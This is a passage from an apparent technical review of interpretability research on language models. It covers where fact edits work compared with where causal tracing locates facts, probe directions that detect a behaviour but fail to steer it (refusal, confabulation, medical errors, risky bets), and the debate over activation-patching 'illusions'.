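| Give a false answer | 68–95% | 0.2 points |
| Give the answer the model gave under noise | 7–75% | 1.5 points |
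| Make the right answer less likely | 64–93% | 0.3 points |
| Make the right answer more likely | 38–91% | 1.1 points |
| Give the right answer in spite of noise | 35–70% | 3.2 points |

The last goal has no practical use, but its set-up is almost identical to that of causal tracing. Even for this goal, tracing improved the prediction only slightly.

### How an edit can work away from the usual site

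Causal tracing measures which vectors carry the fact in the unedited model. An edit only has to write enough of a different answer into the residual stream before the heads that extract the answer read it. Suppose the MLPs in layers 5 to 9 together write 4 units of "in Seattle" at the subject's last token. If we edit layer 12 to write 10 units of "in Paris" there, the later heads copy both, and "in Paris" is stronger by 6 units. Tracing the original model would correctly attribute the fact to layers 5 to 9 and not to layer 12. The edit at layer 12 would still succeed, even though layers 5 to 9 still write "in Seattle".

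Hase and colleagues propose this kind of overriding as an explanation, and sum it up as "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They did not test this explanation, and they note that it would be somewhat surprising if true, since later layers depend on suitable input from earlier ones and reordering a model's layers usually breaks it.

An example in *KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER* (Benz, Stöpler and colleagues, 2026) fits this explanation. When GPT-2 XL completed "Elon Musk was born in", a token related to South Africa first appeared in the logit lens's top ten at layer 39, and "South" ranked first at layer 42. After a ROME edit at layer 17 changed the birthplace to Germany, "Germany" ranked first from layer 24 onward. If the edit had only replaced the stored value, the new answer should have emerged at about the same depth as the old one. But this is a single case, and the logit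 lens can mislead in middle layers.

Both sets of findings can therefore be true. On average, the middle-layer MLPs at the subject's last token carry facts and are a good place to edit. But changing a particular fact by editing a layer does not show that the model stored it there, and Hase and colleagues warn against using successful edits to confirm where a fact is stored.

### Choosing a layer in 2026

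If the best layer hardly depends on the fact, researchers could choose one layer per model. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026) tested this in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* with GPT-2 XL, LLaMA2-7B and Gemma3-12B on five datasets. They tried every layer for every fact, using R-ROME, a corrected version of ROME, and compared the best layer for each fact with the best single layer for the whole dataset. For GPT-2 XL on zsRE, a set of factual questions, accuracy on the edited prompt was 100% with the best layer for each fact and 99.9% with the single layer. The gap was largest on WikiBio, a set of biographical texts, where Gemma3-12B scored 93.0% with the best layer for each fact and 85.4% with the single layer. Good layers varied much more between models than between datasets.

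Trying every layer is slow, so Datta and colleagues also proposed a shortcut that needs no edits. For each layer L, they compute the gradient of the loss with respect to that layer's weights, once for the old answer and once for the new one, and add up the dot products over a small set of facts:

score(L) = Σ ∇_L loss(old answer) · ∇_L loss(new answer)

They then edit the layer with the highest score. Choosing the layer this way took between a thirtieth and a sixtieth of the time needed to try all layers. In GPT-2 XL, R-ROME scored 74.8% on WikiBio's edited prompts at the layer chosen by gradients, against 68.9% at the layer chosen by causal tracing. The advantage was usually smaller, and across three editing methods the layers chosen by gradients improved a combined score by only 1.94% on average. Causal tracing still did better than picking layers at random, so its average over many facts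 is of some use in choosing where to edit.

The traced location of a single fact may be less stable than it looks in the heatmaps. In July, Benz and colleagues traced the location of the Eiffel Tower in GPT-2 XL with three wordings. "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of" peaked at layer 12, "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of" at layer 16, and "The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in" at layer 20. For the Space Needle, the peak moved between layers 14 and 18. They tried only a few facts, and the peaks stayed in the same broad region of a 48-layer model, but a method that edits one layer requires a more exact location.

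Park and Jo's June study covers masked diffusion models, which fill in masked tokens over several steps and can attend to text on both sides. Causal tracing again pointed to early and middle MLPs at the subject's last token. Park and Jo then applied an edit spanning four layers at different depths in each network and compared its success with the tracing effect at the same depth. The rank correlation was 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream, where edits kept working in later layers after the tracing effect had fallen. The 0.98 correlation does not contradict Hase and colleagues, because it compares averages across layers rather than individual facts. Tracing can also peak at a token where edits work less well. In DiffuGPT-m, a small model, it peaked at the subject's first token, where edits succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 91% at the last token.

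Even at a good site, edits worked less often when the new answer was longer. With one-token answers, they worked in 92% of cases in LLaDA and 98% in LLaMA-3-8B, an autoregressive model of the same size. With four tokens, the rates were 27% and 89%. MEMIT had optimised the edit for a fully masked answer, but LLaDA fills in a long answer in steps, so the edit also had to work on partly filled answers. Including these in the optimisation raised LLaDA's four-token rate to 73%.

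### Damage to related facts

Even a successful edit can change facts it should leave alone. After ROME edits, GPT-J gave the right answer for 78.9% of similar subjects, down from 83.0%. An edit can also change what kind of thing the model treats its subject as. Hase and colleagues describe the risk that editing an island's location makes the model treat the island as a university campus. They measured this drift by how much worse the edited model predicted the original model's descriptions of the subject. Editing later layers generally caused less drift, but editing earlier ones did better on most other measures, so the best layer depends partly on which damage matters most.

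The opposite failure is more common. The model repeats the new fact but doesn't correctly answer questions whose answers should follow from it. Datta and colleagues' results on zsRE show this failure when R-ROME is applied at the layers they selected with their gradient method.

| Model | Edited prompt | Rephrased prompt | Consequences | Unrelated facts preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 98.5% | 81.5% | 47.6% | 95.4% |
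| LLaMA2-7B | 96.3% | 89.9% | 59.5% | 99.3% |
| Gemma3-12B | 95.4% | 88.0% | 52.0% | 77.4% |

Park and Jo found larger gaps with RippleEdits, a benchmark for the knock-on effects of an edit. They used MEMIT to make 100 separate edits about well-known people and things. In Qwen2.5-7B, 99 edits succeeded, but the model correctly answered only 6% of questions whose answers followed logically from them, such as who B's sibling is after an edit makes B the sibling of A. It correctly answered 39% of one set of questions that combine the new fact with another fact, and 41% of questions on other facts about the same subject that should not have changed. In LLaMA-3-8B, only 44 edits succeeded, and the three scores were 19%, 45% and 65%. Each model was scored only on its own successful edits, so the scores can't be used to tell which model handles consequences better.

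Some consequences of an edited fact are missing because a ROME edit changes what the model retrieves when it reads the subject's name. For example, "The Space Needle is in" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is" need separate edits.

Editing a single site may not be enough to change a general rule. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models*, studied 200 rules from mathematics and physics, each expressed as a formula, a description and a worked instance. In GPT-J, the effects measured by causal tracing peaked at layers 2 to 4 for formulas and descriptions and at layers 13 to 15 for instances. The researchers altered the rules by editing formulas and descriptions in early layers and instances in middle layers. Averaged over four models, their method scored 13.9 percentage points higher than the best other method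 at applying an altered rule to numbers, and 50.2 points higher on consistency across the three forms. Tracing seems to have helped, but the other methods edited each form separately, so some of the gain may come from editing all three forms together rather than from the choice of layers.

### Collapse and repeated edits

A single ROME edit can ruin the whole model. Benz and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL to complete "China is located on the continent of" with "Antarctica", and perplexity on ordinary text rose about fiftyfold. They chose this example because earlier work had linked such collapses to single-token subjects at the start of the prompt. Edits to "Sri Lanka", which has more than one token, and to "Germany" in the middle of a prompt did not cause this damage.

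The cause is the denominator of the update formula, which was off by a factor of about a thousand in the China edit. If the denominator in the two-by-two example were a thousand times smaller, every entry of Δ would be a thousand times larger. The derivation assumes the same key throughout, so R-ROME always uses the averaged key. With that correction, the China edit no longer caused a collapse.

The damage to a model's general abilities can be small when researchers insert many facts in one batch. Park and Jo used MEMIT to make 500, 1,000 and 2,000 edits at once in two diffusion models and averaged accuracy over six benchmarks of language understanding and knowledge.

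| Model | No edits | 500 edits | 1,000 edits | 2,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | 76.3% | 76.2% | 76.8% | 76.8% |
| Dream | 70.5% | 70.5% | 69.5% | 72.0% |

The edited models did not write more repetitively either, and they recalled facts about similar subjects roughly as well as before. The recall test is weak, because they recalled fewer than a fifth of those facts even without edits.

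Making edits one after another is harder. ROME's matrix C comes from the original model's activations on general text, so it doesn't specifically protect facts inserted by earlier edits, and small disturbances from each edit can add up. Gupta and colleagues reported in 2024 that editing at scale leads to gradual and eventually catastrophic forgetting. Datta and colleagues found that models withstood consecutive edits better when the layers were chosen by gradients rather than by causal tracing.

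## Directions that detect a behaviour but do not control it

A direction in the residual stream can predict a behaviour perfectly without influencing it. In AxBench, probe weights detected concepts as well as the difference in means did, but steered only about a third as well. Similarly, Hase and colleagues found that tracing a fact to certain layers hardly helps to predict where an edit will work.

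### A signal that the output layer ignores

Suppose the stream at the last token of a question has two entries, a and b, and the model begins its reply with either "Sorry" or "The". The unembedding vector is (1, 0) for "Sorry" and (0, 0) for "The", so the reply begins with "Sorry" whenever a is positive. An earlier component that responds to unfamiliar names writes to both entries, so they always have the same sign.

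| Name in the question | (a, b) | First word | With b reversed | First word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | (2, 3) | "Sorry" | (2, −3) | "Sorry" |
| Unfamiliar | (1, 3) | "Sorry" | (1, −3) | "Sorry" |
| Familiar | (−1, −3) | "The" | (−1, 3) | "The" |
| Familiar | (−2, −3) | "The" | (−2, 3) | "The" |

Like the fourth entry in the four-number example, b affects neither logit, but a probe could predict the first word every time from b alone.

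The difference in means between the two groups is (3, 6). Subtracting it from (2, 3) gives (−1, −3), and the first word changes to "The". Only the 3 in the first entry causes this change. How well a direction steers depends on how much of it later components read, which a probe's accuracy does not measure.

### Amnesic probing and concept erasure

Researchers can also delete information from a model to test whether the model uses it. Elazar and colleagues introduced this test, called amnesic probing, in 2021. They removed properties such as a word's part of speech from the vectors of BERT, a model that fills in masked words, and measured how much worse its predictions became. The decline did not correlate with how well a probe could detect the property.

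One way to delete a property from a model's vectors is to train a linear classifier to detect it, remove the direction the classifier uses, and repeat until a new classifier can do no better than guess. Later methods aim to remove less. LEACE, from 2023, makes the smallest change that gives the examples with each value of the property the same average vector, which is enough to stop any linear classifier from doing better than guessing. For a property with two values, removing the direction between the two averages also makes them equal, but it usually changes the vectors more than necessary.

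If erasing a direction changes the model's output, that does not necessarily mean the model uses the feature the direction was meant to remove. In the example, deleting b has no effect on the output. Erasing the difference-in-means direction turns (2, 3) into (0.4, −0.2) and (1, 3) into (−0.4, 0.2), so the second reply now begins with "The". This happens because the erased direction overlaps with a, which the model uses, but it could easily be mistaken for evidence that the model uses b.

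### A direction for output format

Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, compared detecting a behaviour with steering it in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers and a residual stream of 2,304 dimensions. They began with a behaviour that one direction both detects and controls. When asked for JSON, a structured data format, the model always put its answer inside code-block markers unless the prompt told it not to.

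They subtracted the unembedding vector for the opening marker from the one for "{", the first character of plain JSON, and scaled the result to length one. The dot product with this direction separated runs with markers from runs without them. Adding the direction in the last six layers, at a strength of 3.5, removed the markers from every answer, and all the answers were still valid and correct. None of 100 random directions or 10 directions built from unrelated pairs of tokens had this effect.

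The success owes much to how the researchers built the direction. As with "are" and "is" in the four-number example, adding the difference between two tokens' unembedding vectors just before the unembedding always favours the first token over the second. The direction comes from the output vocabulary and lies close to the output, so adding it does little more than raise the score of "{". Similarly, measuring it late in the network shows which of the two tokens the model is about to write. When the researchers instead computed a direction from the stream vectors of runs with and without markers, the new direction was nearly at right angles to the first.

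### Invented places and people

The second behaviour was making up answers about things that do not exist. Galeone and colleagues wrote 50 questions about invented entities, such as "What is the capital of Norlandia?", and 50 about real ones. Gemma made up answers to about 70% of the questions about invented entities. Yet from layer 5 onwards, a linear probe separated the two sets with an AUC of 1.000, so it ranked every invented entity above every real one.

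The researchers conclude that the model represents its own uncertainty. As further support, the output of one attention head also distinguished obscure real entities from well-known ones, with an AUC of 0.993. But the length of the entity's input embedding alone, before any layer has run, classified 83% of cases correctly, so some of the signal may reflect unusual names rather than anything the model has computed.

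To measure the angle between the detecting and steering directions, they built the detecting direction from unembedding vectors rather than the probe's weights. They took the average vector for five cautious opening words (such as "Unfortunately" and "There") and subtracted the average for five confident ones (such as "The" and "Paris"). They built a refusal direction the same way, subtracting the average for "The", "Yes", "is" and "It" from the average for "No", "cannot", "doesn't" and "I". Refusal here means declining to answer because the entity does not exist. They also computed the difference in means between invented and real entities.

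| Pair of directions | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| Cautious words and refusal | 0.12 |
| Difference in means and refusal | −0.06 |
| Cautious words and difference in means | 0.11 |

The cosine between two random directions in this space is typically about 0.02 in magnitude. The cautious-word direction and the difference in means are nearly perpendicular, but both separated invented entities from real ones almost perfectly.

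Adding the difference in means made the model refuse less and fabricate more. The cautious-word direction worked better than the paper's title suggests. At a strength of 15 in the last six layers, it lowered the fabrication rate on 100 invented entities from about 70% to about 40%, and the model still answered all 50 questions about real entities.

Galeone and colleagues then rotated the cautious-word direction towards refusal:

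d(θ) = cos θ · d_detect + sin θ · d_refuse⊥

The last vector is the part of the refusal direction perpendicular to the detecting direction, scaled to length 1. Rotating the detecting direction 15° toward the refusal direction raises the cosine between them from 0.12 to 0.37. The researchers chose this angle in a trial with 20 invented entities. Gemma refused on 12 of them without steering, 17 with the detecting direction, 18 with the rotated direction, and 16 with the perpendicular part alone. The three steered counts are too close to show that any of these directions controls refusal better than the others.

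They tested the rotated direction on 115 other questions.

| Questions | Measure | No push | Rotated by 15° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obviously invented names (30) | Refused | 40% | 73% |
| Plausible inventions, such as a false treaty (30) | Refused | 13% | 60% |
| Easy real facts (25) | Correct | 100% | 100% |
| Obscure real facts (20) | Correct | 100% | 95% |
| Real names that sound invented (10) | Correct | 60% | 60% |

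The push recovers part of the missing control and causes only one wrong refusal. But the researchers did not test the unrotated direction on these questions, so the gain may not come from the rotation.

### Why the angle does not predict control

Galeone and colleagues found that the cosine between the detecting and steering directions does not predict whether a behaviour can be steered. When they built the two directions independently, the cosine was near chance for output format too, although format is easy to steer. The format directions had seemed perfectly aligned only because they had used the same vector for both.

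The cosine also did not track behaviour across models. Llama 3.2 1B had a cosine of 0.20 and refused every question about invented entities, while Gemma 2 2B had a cosine of 0.12 and fabricated most of its answers. The researchers suggest checking instead whether the direction that steers also detects. The format direction does, with an AUC near 1, but the refusal direction separates invented from real entities with an AUC of only about 0.7. This comparison covers only two behaviours.

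They still regard the small positive cosine as a stable sign of the gap, because it stayed between 0.12 and 0.20 in four models and was the same in Gemma 2 2B before and after instruction tuning. Their word lists offer a simpler explanation. "I" is on the positive side of both directions, "The" is on the negative side of both, and "It" is on opposite sides. Each word has a weight of 1/5 in the detecting direction and 1/4 in the refusal direction. If all the token vectors were equally long and every pair equally similar, these shared words alone would give a cosine of

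(1/20 + 1/20 − 1/20) / (√0.4 × √0.5) ≈ 0.11

which is almost exactly what the researchers measured in Gemma. They used the same lists for every model, so this would also help to explain why the value is so stable.

### Medical errors and risky bets

Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, tried to correct mistakes on medical exam questions. Llama-3.1-8B answered each training question ten times. Liu labelled a wrong answer "overthinking" if it was longer than 200 tokens and at least six of the ten answers were right. Because nearly all wrong answers were longer than 200 tokens, the label mainly identifies mistakes on questions that the model usually gets right.

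A probe at the last token of the finished answer distinguished overthinking mistakes from others with 71.6% accuracy. Always choosing the larger group would have given 66.7%, and the probe found only 34% of the overthinking cases. Balanced accuracy, which gives both groups equal weight, was 62.3%. It was 54.4% at the end of the question, before the model had written anything, so most of the signal appears while the model is answering.

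Liu then tried 29 versions of steering with fixed vectors, including differences in means, probe weights, and steering at several layers at once. None reliably raised accuracy on up to 1,273 new questions. The main version changed accuracy by −0.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.8 to 2.4). Yet in three versions that Liu examined more closely, steering changed 38 to 56% of the answers, so the vectors affected the model's output without reliably making it more accurate.

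Liu's explanation is that the error signal shares directions with the computation the task requires. On average, 88% of the squared length of the vectors for different kinds of mistake lay along a direction common to all of them, and pushing along it lowered accuracy by 12.1 points. Removing the difference in means for overthinking at layer 16 lowered accuracy by 3.6 points. On a subset of 300 questions, removing random directions barely changed accuracy. As in the two-entry example, these drops in accuracy do not show whether the model uses the error signal itself or something else along the same direction.

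A small trained network that changed each stream vector according to its content raised accuracy by 2.8 points. This suggests that a more flexible intervention can make some use of the signal, but the result is tentative because accuracy without steering varied between 64.0% and 67.4% across runs. The stream vectors were also useful without steering. When Liu discarded the 40% of answers that a separate correctness probe rated lowest, accuracy on the rest was 72.3%, a gain of 5.5 points.

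*Representation Without Control* (Walsh and Barkett, 2026) studied the realisation effect, in which people tend to take more risks after a loss that is still on paper and fewer after one they have settled. Walsh and Barkett used 756 pairs of prompts to compute a direction at layer 18 of Gemma 3 4B, the difference in mean activations between settled and open outcomes. In another 756 pairs, the settled version scored higher along this direction 91% of the time. It did so 81% of the time in 324 pairs that asked the model to place a bet or make an investment.

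They added the direction at the final token while the model chose a wager of 1 to 1,000 Swiss francs and a risk level from 1 to 5. The median change was zero for both choices at every strength. The average wager rose by 7 to 15 francs whether they pushed towards "settled" or towards "open".

Walsh and Barkett also tested whether steering could change how the model classified the same situations. The model classified 14.0% of them as settled without steering, 19.8% when steered towards "settled" and 12.0% when steered towards "open". This control was also flawed, since it used a slightly different direction and some prompts contained the instructions twice. But if steering barely changes whether the model judges a loss to be settled, the unchanged wagers are weak evidence about whether that judgement affects its bets.

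The researchers argue that even a push that was too weak should have had opposite effects in opposite directions. However, if a model gives one number a much higher probability than the others, its answer may not change until the push passes some threshold. The researchers propose trying layers 14 to 22 and adding the vector at every position.

### A probe for the coming reply

In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) trained probes to predict what a model was about to do. Qwen3-1.7B received 784 factual questions, many about events after its training data ended. It answered 235 correctly, declined to answer 147, and gave wrong answers to 402. Kazei calls the wrong answers confabulations.

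A probe at the last token of the question predicted with 89.4% accuracy whether the model would refuse or confabulate. Kazei compared this with classifiers that used only information about the question. The best of these reached 82.0%, so the model's internal state added 7.4 points. The margin was 16.3 points in Gemma 2 2B but only 2.2 in Llama 3.2 3B, which is within the noise.

Kazei then added a probe direction to Qwen's residual stream once, at the last token of the question and directly after the last layer. The table gives the results for 30 confabulations and 30 refusals. The size of each push is given relative to the typical length of the stream vector.

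| Push | Confabulations: reply opens like a refusal | Confabulations: whole reply becomes a refusal | Refusals: reply is still a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.2 | 0% | 10% | 17% |
| −0.3 | 3% | 0% | 40% |
| None | 10% | 0% | 100% |
| +0.3 | 50% | 13% | 100% |
| +0.9 | 97% | 30% | 100% |

At a push of +0.9, almost every reply opened like a refusal, usually with "As", the first word of "As of my knowledge cutoff". But most of these replies went on to answer. When Kazei forced the model to begin with "As" without changing the stream, 37% of the replies became refusals. The direction seems to control the opening word, and the rest of the reply seems to depend on that word and the model's knowledge.

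In Gemma 2 2B, the model that Galeone and colleagues used, moderate pushes turned 30 to 40% of confabulations into refusals, compared with 3 to 20% for random directions. The two studies disagree less than it seems, because their probes predict different things. Galeone and colleagues trained their probe to recognise invented entities, a property of the question. Kazei's probe predicts the reply, so its direction is more likely to contain something that the output layer uses. Walsh and Barkett also started from a property of the prompt, while Liu started from the model's completed answers.

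Kazei found no such control over whether an answer is correct. A probe predicted correctness with 82.4% accuracy, only 2.4 points above the best classifier without access to the residual stream. The strongest pushes either way along the direction turned 17% of wrong answers into right ones, mostly on questions where the model had nearly found the answer. A model can begin a refusal to any question, but a correct answer requires a particular fact, which a fixed direction cannot supply.

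Even among probes for refusal, accuracy was a poor predictor of control. Kazei trained one probe on the stream after the final normalisation, with 89.4% accuracy, and another on the stream before it, with 88.9%. At a push of 0.9, directions obtained from the stream after normalisation changed the opening word to a refusal in 92% of cases, compared with 41% for directions obtained from the stream before it.

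### What a failed push can mean

A push can fail even if the model uses the information. In the two-entry example, suppose a head in layer 5 reads b and uses it to set a. Reversing b in layer 10 then changes nothing, because the model has already used it. A push can also miss the position that later heads read from, or be too weak to change which token scores highest. If the direction is entangled with the task, the push may correct some answers and make as many others wrong.

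The most useful control is a vector of the same length as the one that failed, trained to produce the desired output at the same layer and position. Kazei ran this test on 201 confabulations. At 0.3 times the length of the stream vector, the trained vector changed the opening word every time, while the probe direction did so in 35% of cases. The layer, position and length were therefore adequate, and the probe direction was less effective. If the trained vector had also failed, the test would have been weak evidence about the probe direction.

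Liu's main control was weaker. Adding a refusal vector in layers 26 to 28 raised the number of refusals from 4 to at most 9 out of 50 prompts, which confirms that the code worked. But Liu added most of the medical vectors around the middle of the network. The trained network at layer 16 is closer to the control needed, since its changes were about as large as those of the fixed vectors.

A trained vector cannot show whether the model normally uses the information. Testing this requires erasing the information and checking what else the erasure damages.

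| Possible reason for a failed push | Test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The place has too little influence, or the push is too weak | Train a vector of the same length at the same place | The trained vector fails too |
| The model reads the signal at another layer or position | Repeat the push at other layers and positions | The push works there |
| The direction is entangled with the task | Erase the direction and test other abilities | Other abilities suffer more than after erasing random directions |
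| The model does not use the information | Erase it at every layer and position until newly trained probes fail | The behaviour does not change |

The last test covers only information that a linear probe can find. It has to include every layer because the model may use a signal in an early layer and still carry it through later ones. Liu erased one direction at one layer. Galeone and colleagues removed the cautious-word direction near the output, and Gemma's prediction for the "Norlandia" question hardly changed. An earlier layer could already have used the signal by then. The difference in means also still separated invented entities from real ones, along a direction nearly perpendicular to the one they removed.

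## What a successful intervention proves about a direction

A successful intervention on a direction, like a failed one, has several possible explanations. Suppose researchers compute a refusal direction as a difference in means and add it to the residual stream, and the model starts to refuse harmless requests. If they conclude that the model "has a refusal direction", they could be making any of four different claims.

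| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Adding the direction produces the behaviour | On new prompts, the behaviour appears more often than with random vectors of the same length |
| Removing the direction prevents the behaviour | The behaviour stops when researchers remove the direction at every layer and position, and other abilities survive |
| The model uses the direction in ordinary runs | The amount of it varies with the behaviour in unaltered runs, and exchanging these amounts between prompts changes the output as expected |
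| The direction represents the named concept and nothing else | The amount follows the concept when length, topic and wording vary independently, and changing the amount leaves unrelated behaviour alone |

Showing that adding a direction causes a behaviour doesn't show that removing it prevents the behaviour, or the reverse. Suppose a model refuses whenever its activation along either of two directions, a or b, is above 1. Adding enough of a then produces a refusal on any prompt, but removing a doesn't prevent refusal on a prompt where the activation along b is 2. If the model instead refuses only when both activations are above 1, removing a always prevents refusal, but adding a has no effect on refusal where the activation along b is zero. Removal is also harder to interpret because of self-repair, in which later components compensate for what was removed. And a direction that the model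 uses to refuse may also carry something else, such as a formal tone.

### Different vectors with the same effect

A steering test compares outputs, so it cannot separate two vectors if later layers ignore the difference between them. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, derive this for a linear readout. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the stream at the steering layer. For a small strength α, adding a vector v changes the logits by about

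αJv

If n is a vector for which Jn = 0, then

J(v + n) = Jv + Jn = Jv

So v plus any multiple of n has the same effect as v, which gives infinitely many vectors pointing in different directions. If the stream has d dimensions, there are d − rank(J) independent choices of n.

In the four-number example, adding s = (0, −2, 1, 0) raised the gap between "are" and "is" by 5. The fourth entry is zero in both verbs' vectors, so adding (0, −2, 1, 5) also raises the gap by 5, although its cosine similarity with s is only 0.41. The two effects are no longer equal after normalisation. If we add each vector to the embedding (2, 1, 0, 0) and divide the result by its root mean square, the gap is 2.45 with the first vector and 1.08 with the second.

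The proof assumes that the later layers are smooth enough for the linear approximation, that the prompts vary enough to reveal the trait, and that steering can affect the output. It also requires J to have a rank below d, which isn't guaranteed, because a model's vocabulary has many more tokens than its stream has dimensions. J also changes from prompt to prompt, so the two vectors are equivalent everywhere only if the same n has no effect on any prompt. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, looked for a direction in GPT-2 small's stream after layer 8 that has no effect on any later component, and found none. In practice, then, the argument applies to directions that have very little effect, or that don't affect the trait being measured.

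Venkatesh and Kurapath tested whether adding a random vector at right angles to a steering vector changes its effect. They used five traits, including formality and truthfulness, in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B. For each trait, they computed a steering vector from 50 pairs of prompts and applied it at a middle layer on 100 new prompts, with and without a random perpendicular vector of length one. Classifiers scored the replies for the trait. The researchers measured the difference between the two average scores in standard deviations (Cohen's d) and counted anything below 0.2 as negligible. With ten random vectors per trait, the average d was 0.119 in Llama and 0.131 in Qwen.

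This doesn't show that later layers ignored the random vectors. In another test, Venkatesh and Kurapath made the perpendicular vector as long as the steering vector, and adding it moved the next-token logits 54 to 105% as far as steering had. They note that this shift was 27 to 53% smaller than the distance between the logits under the steering vector and those under a random vector of the same length. But the distance between two perpendicular vectors of equal length is √2 times their length. If later layers responded equally to every direction, the ratio of the two logit distances would therefore be 1/√2, or 0.71, and in Qwen it was between 0.67 and 0.73.

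The researchers also compared the difference in means with the direction in which activations varied most. The two had similar effects on the trait scores, although their cosine similarity ranged from −0.54 to 0.32. The lowest value was for sentiment in Llama, where the vectors point in partly opposite directions. Two vectors could score alike because neither changes sentiment much, so the comparison means little unless each has a clear effect of its own. In a further test with different topics and genres, the difference made by a perpendicular vector reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness, which the researchers attribute to noisy classifiers.

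The experiment therefore supports a weaker conclusion than the proof does. Many different vectors can produce similar trait scores while changing the output in other ways, so a trait score cannot identify which of them the model itself uses. This is consistent with the three refusal vectors, which pointed in different directions but worked through largely the same circuit.

### Patching through an idle direction

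Makelov and colleagues showed that patching one direction, while leaving the rest of the vector alone, can change the output through a route the model doesn't normally use. Researchers often patch this way, and the problem can arise even though the patched values come from the model's own run on another prompt.

Their toy network turns an input x into the hidden vector (x, 0, x) and computes its output as twice the second entry plus the third. The output therefore equals x. The first entry varies with the input but has no effect. The second would have an effect, but it is always zero. To patch from a source vector h′ into h along a direction v of length one, we compute

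h ← h + (h′ · v − h · v) v

Suppose the input is 1 and we patch from a run on which it was 5.

| What we patch | Hidden vector | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First entry | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second entry | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First and second entries | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| Third entry | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |

Patching along (1, 1, 0)/√2 works as well as patching the entry that carries the input. The first entry differs between the two runs, and the patch spreads this difference over the first two entries, so the second becomes 2. Patching both of these entries completely has no effect, because the second then keeps its usual value of zero.

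Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small on the task about Mary and John. They used distributed alignment search to look for a direction that records which of the two names comes first. This method uses gradient descent to find a direction along which patching changes the output as desired. They searched at the last token, both in the neurons of layer 8's MLP and in the residual stream after that layer. Both places lie between the S-inhibition heads, which write the position signal, and the name movers, which read it. The original study of this circuit had found no significant role for this MLP.

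The MLP has 3,072 neurons but writes to a stream of 768 dimensions, so its output matrix maps at least three quarters of the dimensions of neuron activation space to zero. For directions in the stream, the researchers used the name movers' query matrices to decide which part counts as read. In the next table, a fall of more than 100% means the average preference switched to the wrong name.

| What they patched | Fall in the logit difference | Answers changed |
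|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Only the part of it that the output matrix reads | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Only the part of it that the name movers' queries read | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The MLP direction fails two tests. It loses most of its effect without the part that the output matrix maps to zero, and intervening on the whole MLP has no useful effect. The stream direction passes both tests, and it has a cosine similarity of 0.78 with a separately computed direction, the one that most strongly shifts the name movers' attention. Replacing the MLP's weights with random matrices still left a direction with an even stronger effect on the output, so such a direction can exist without any computation that the MLP has learned.

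The same mechanism may explain why edits work in layers where tracing doesn't locate the fact. For layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, Makelov and colleagues built interventions on a single direction that closely imitated ROME edits. In the layers where they compared the two, removing the part of the direction that the output matrix ignores cut the rewrite score to below 0.001. An edit can write a new answer through a route that the MLP did not use for that fact.

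### The reply to the illusion argument

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to the word "illusion". The group includes the developers of distributed alignment search. They argue that information can be spread over directions that later components partly ignore, and that this is normal in a network. A test that penalises it could therefore reject good explanations.

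Wu and colleagues use the third entry of the toy network as their example, the direction (0, 0, 1), which both sides accept. The output reads only the part (0, 0.4, 0.2) of this direction. Patching with this shorter vector raises the output from 1 to only 1.8, which is 20% of the intended change to 5. The patching formula, however, requires a vector of length one. They state that rescaling would make the loss worse, but rescaling (0, 0.4, 0.2) to length one gives an output of 5, which restores the whole effect.

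This doesn't make the test informative in the toy network, because the misleading direction also passes. The readable part of (1, 1, 0)/√2 lies along the same line, so after rescaling it also gives 5. The network has only one output number, so it reads only one direction, and the readable part of every direction that has an effect lies along that line. The test is more informative in GPT-2, where the output matrix reads up to 768 dimensions and removing the ignored part did distinguish the two learned directions.

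The intervention reduced the average logit difference of about 3.5 by 46.7%, which lowers the odds in favour of the right name from about 33 to 1 to about 6.5 to 1. This is a large effect for one direction in an MLP that normally contributes almost nothing, although it changed only 4.2% of answers. Wu and colleagues also regard that 4.2% as a failure to find anything. They point out that a 50% fall in the logit difference could be trivial, for instance if the probability of the right name only dropped from 0.505 to 0.5025, but the difference here was much larger to begin with.

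Their criticism of a separate experiment on facts is stronger. In that experiment, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on one pair of facts, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, and tested it on the same pair. A direction that only makes the model return the other prompt's answer would pass this test. The name experiment doesn't have this weakness, because its test sentences used different names, objects and templates. The criticism also doesn't affect the comparison with ROME, which doesn't depend on those trained directions.

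The two groups agree more than their papers' titles suggest. When Wu and colleagues repeated the name experiment, they changed about 70% of answers with a direction in the residual stream and 4% with one in the MLP, and they also concluded that the MLP carries almost no information about position. A patch optimised by gradient descent can produce the right output without showing that the model uses that direction, so researchers should also patch the whole component and check which parts of the direction later components read. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) notes that researchers still dispute how often such patches mislead in practice.

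Makelov and colleagues recommend searching for directions in the residual stream, because all components at a position write to it, so no earlier component can bypass a patch there. Successful interventions on the stream are less likely to mislead, but they still don't prove that the model normally uses the direction, since a trained steering vector may never occur in ordinary runs.

### Several directions and curved sets of points

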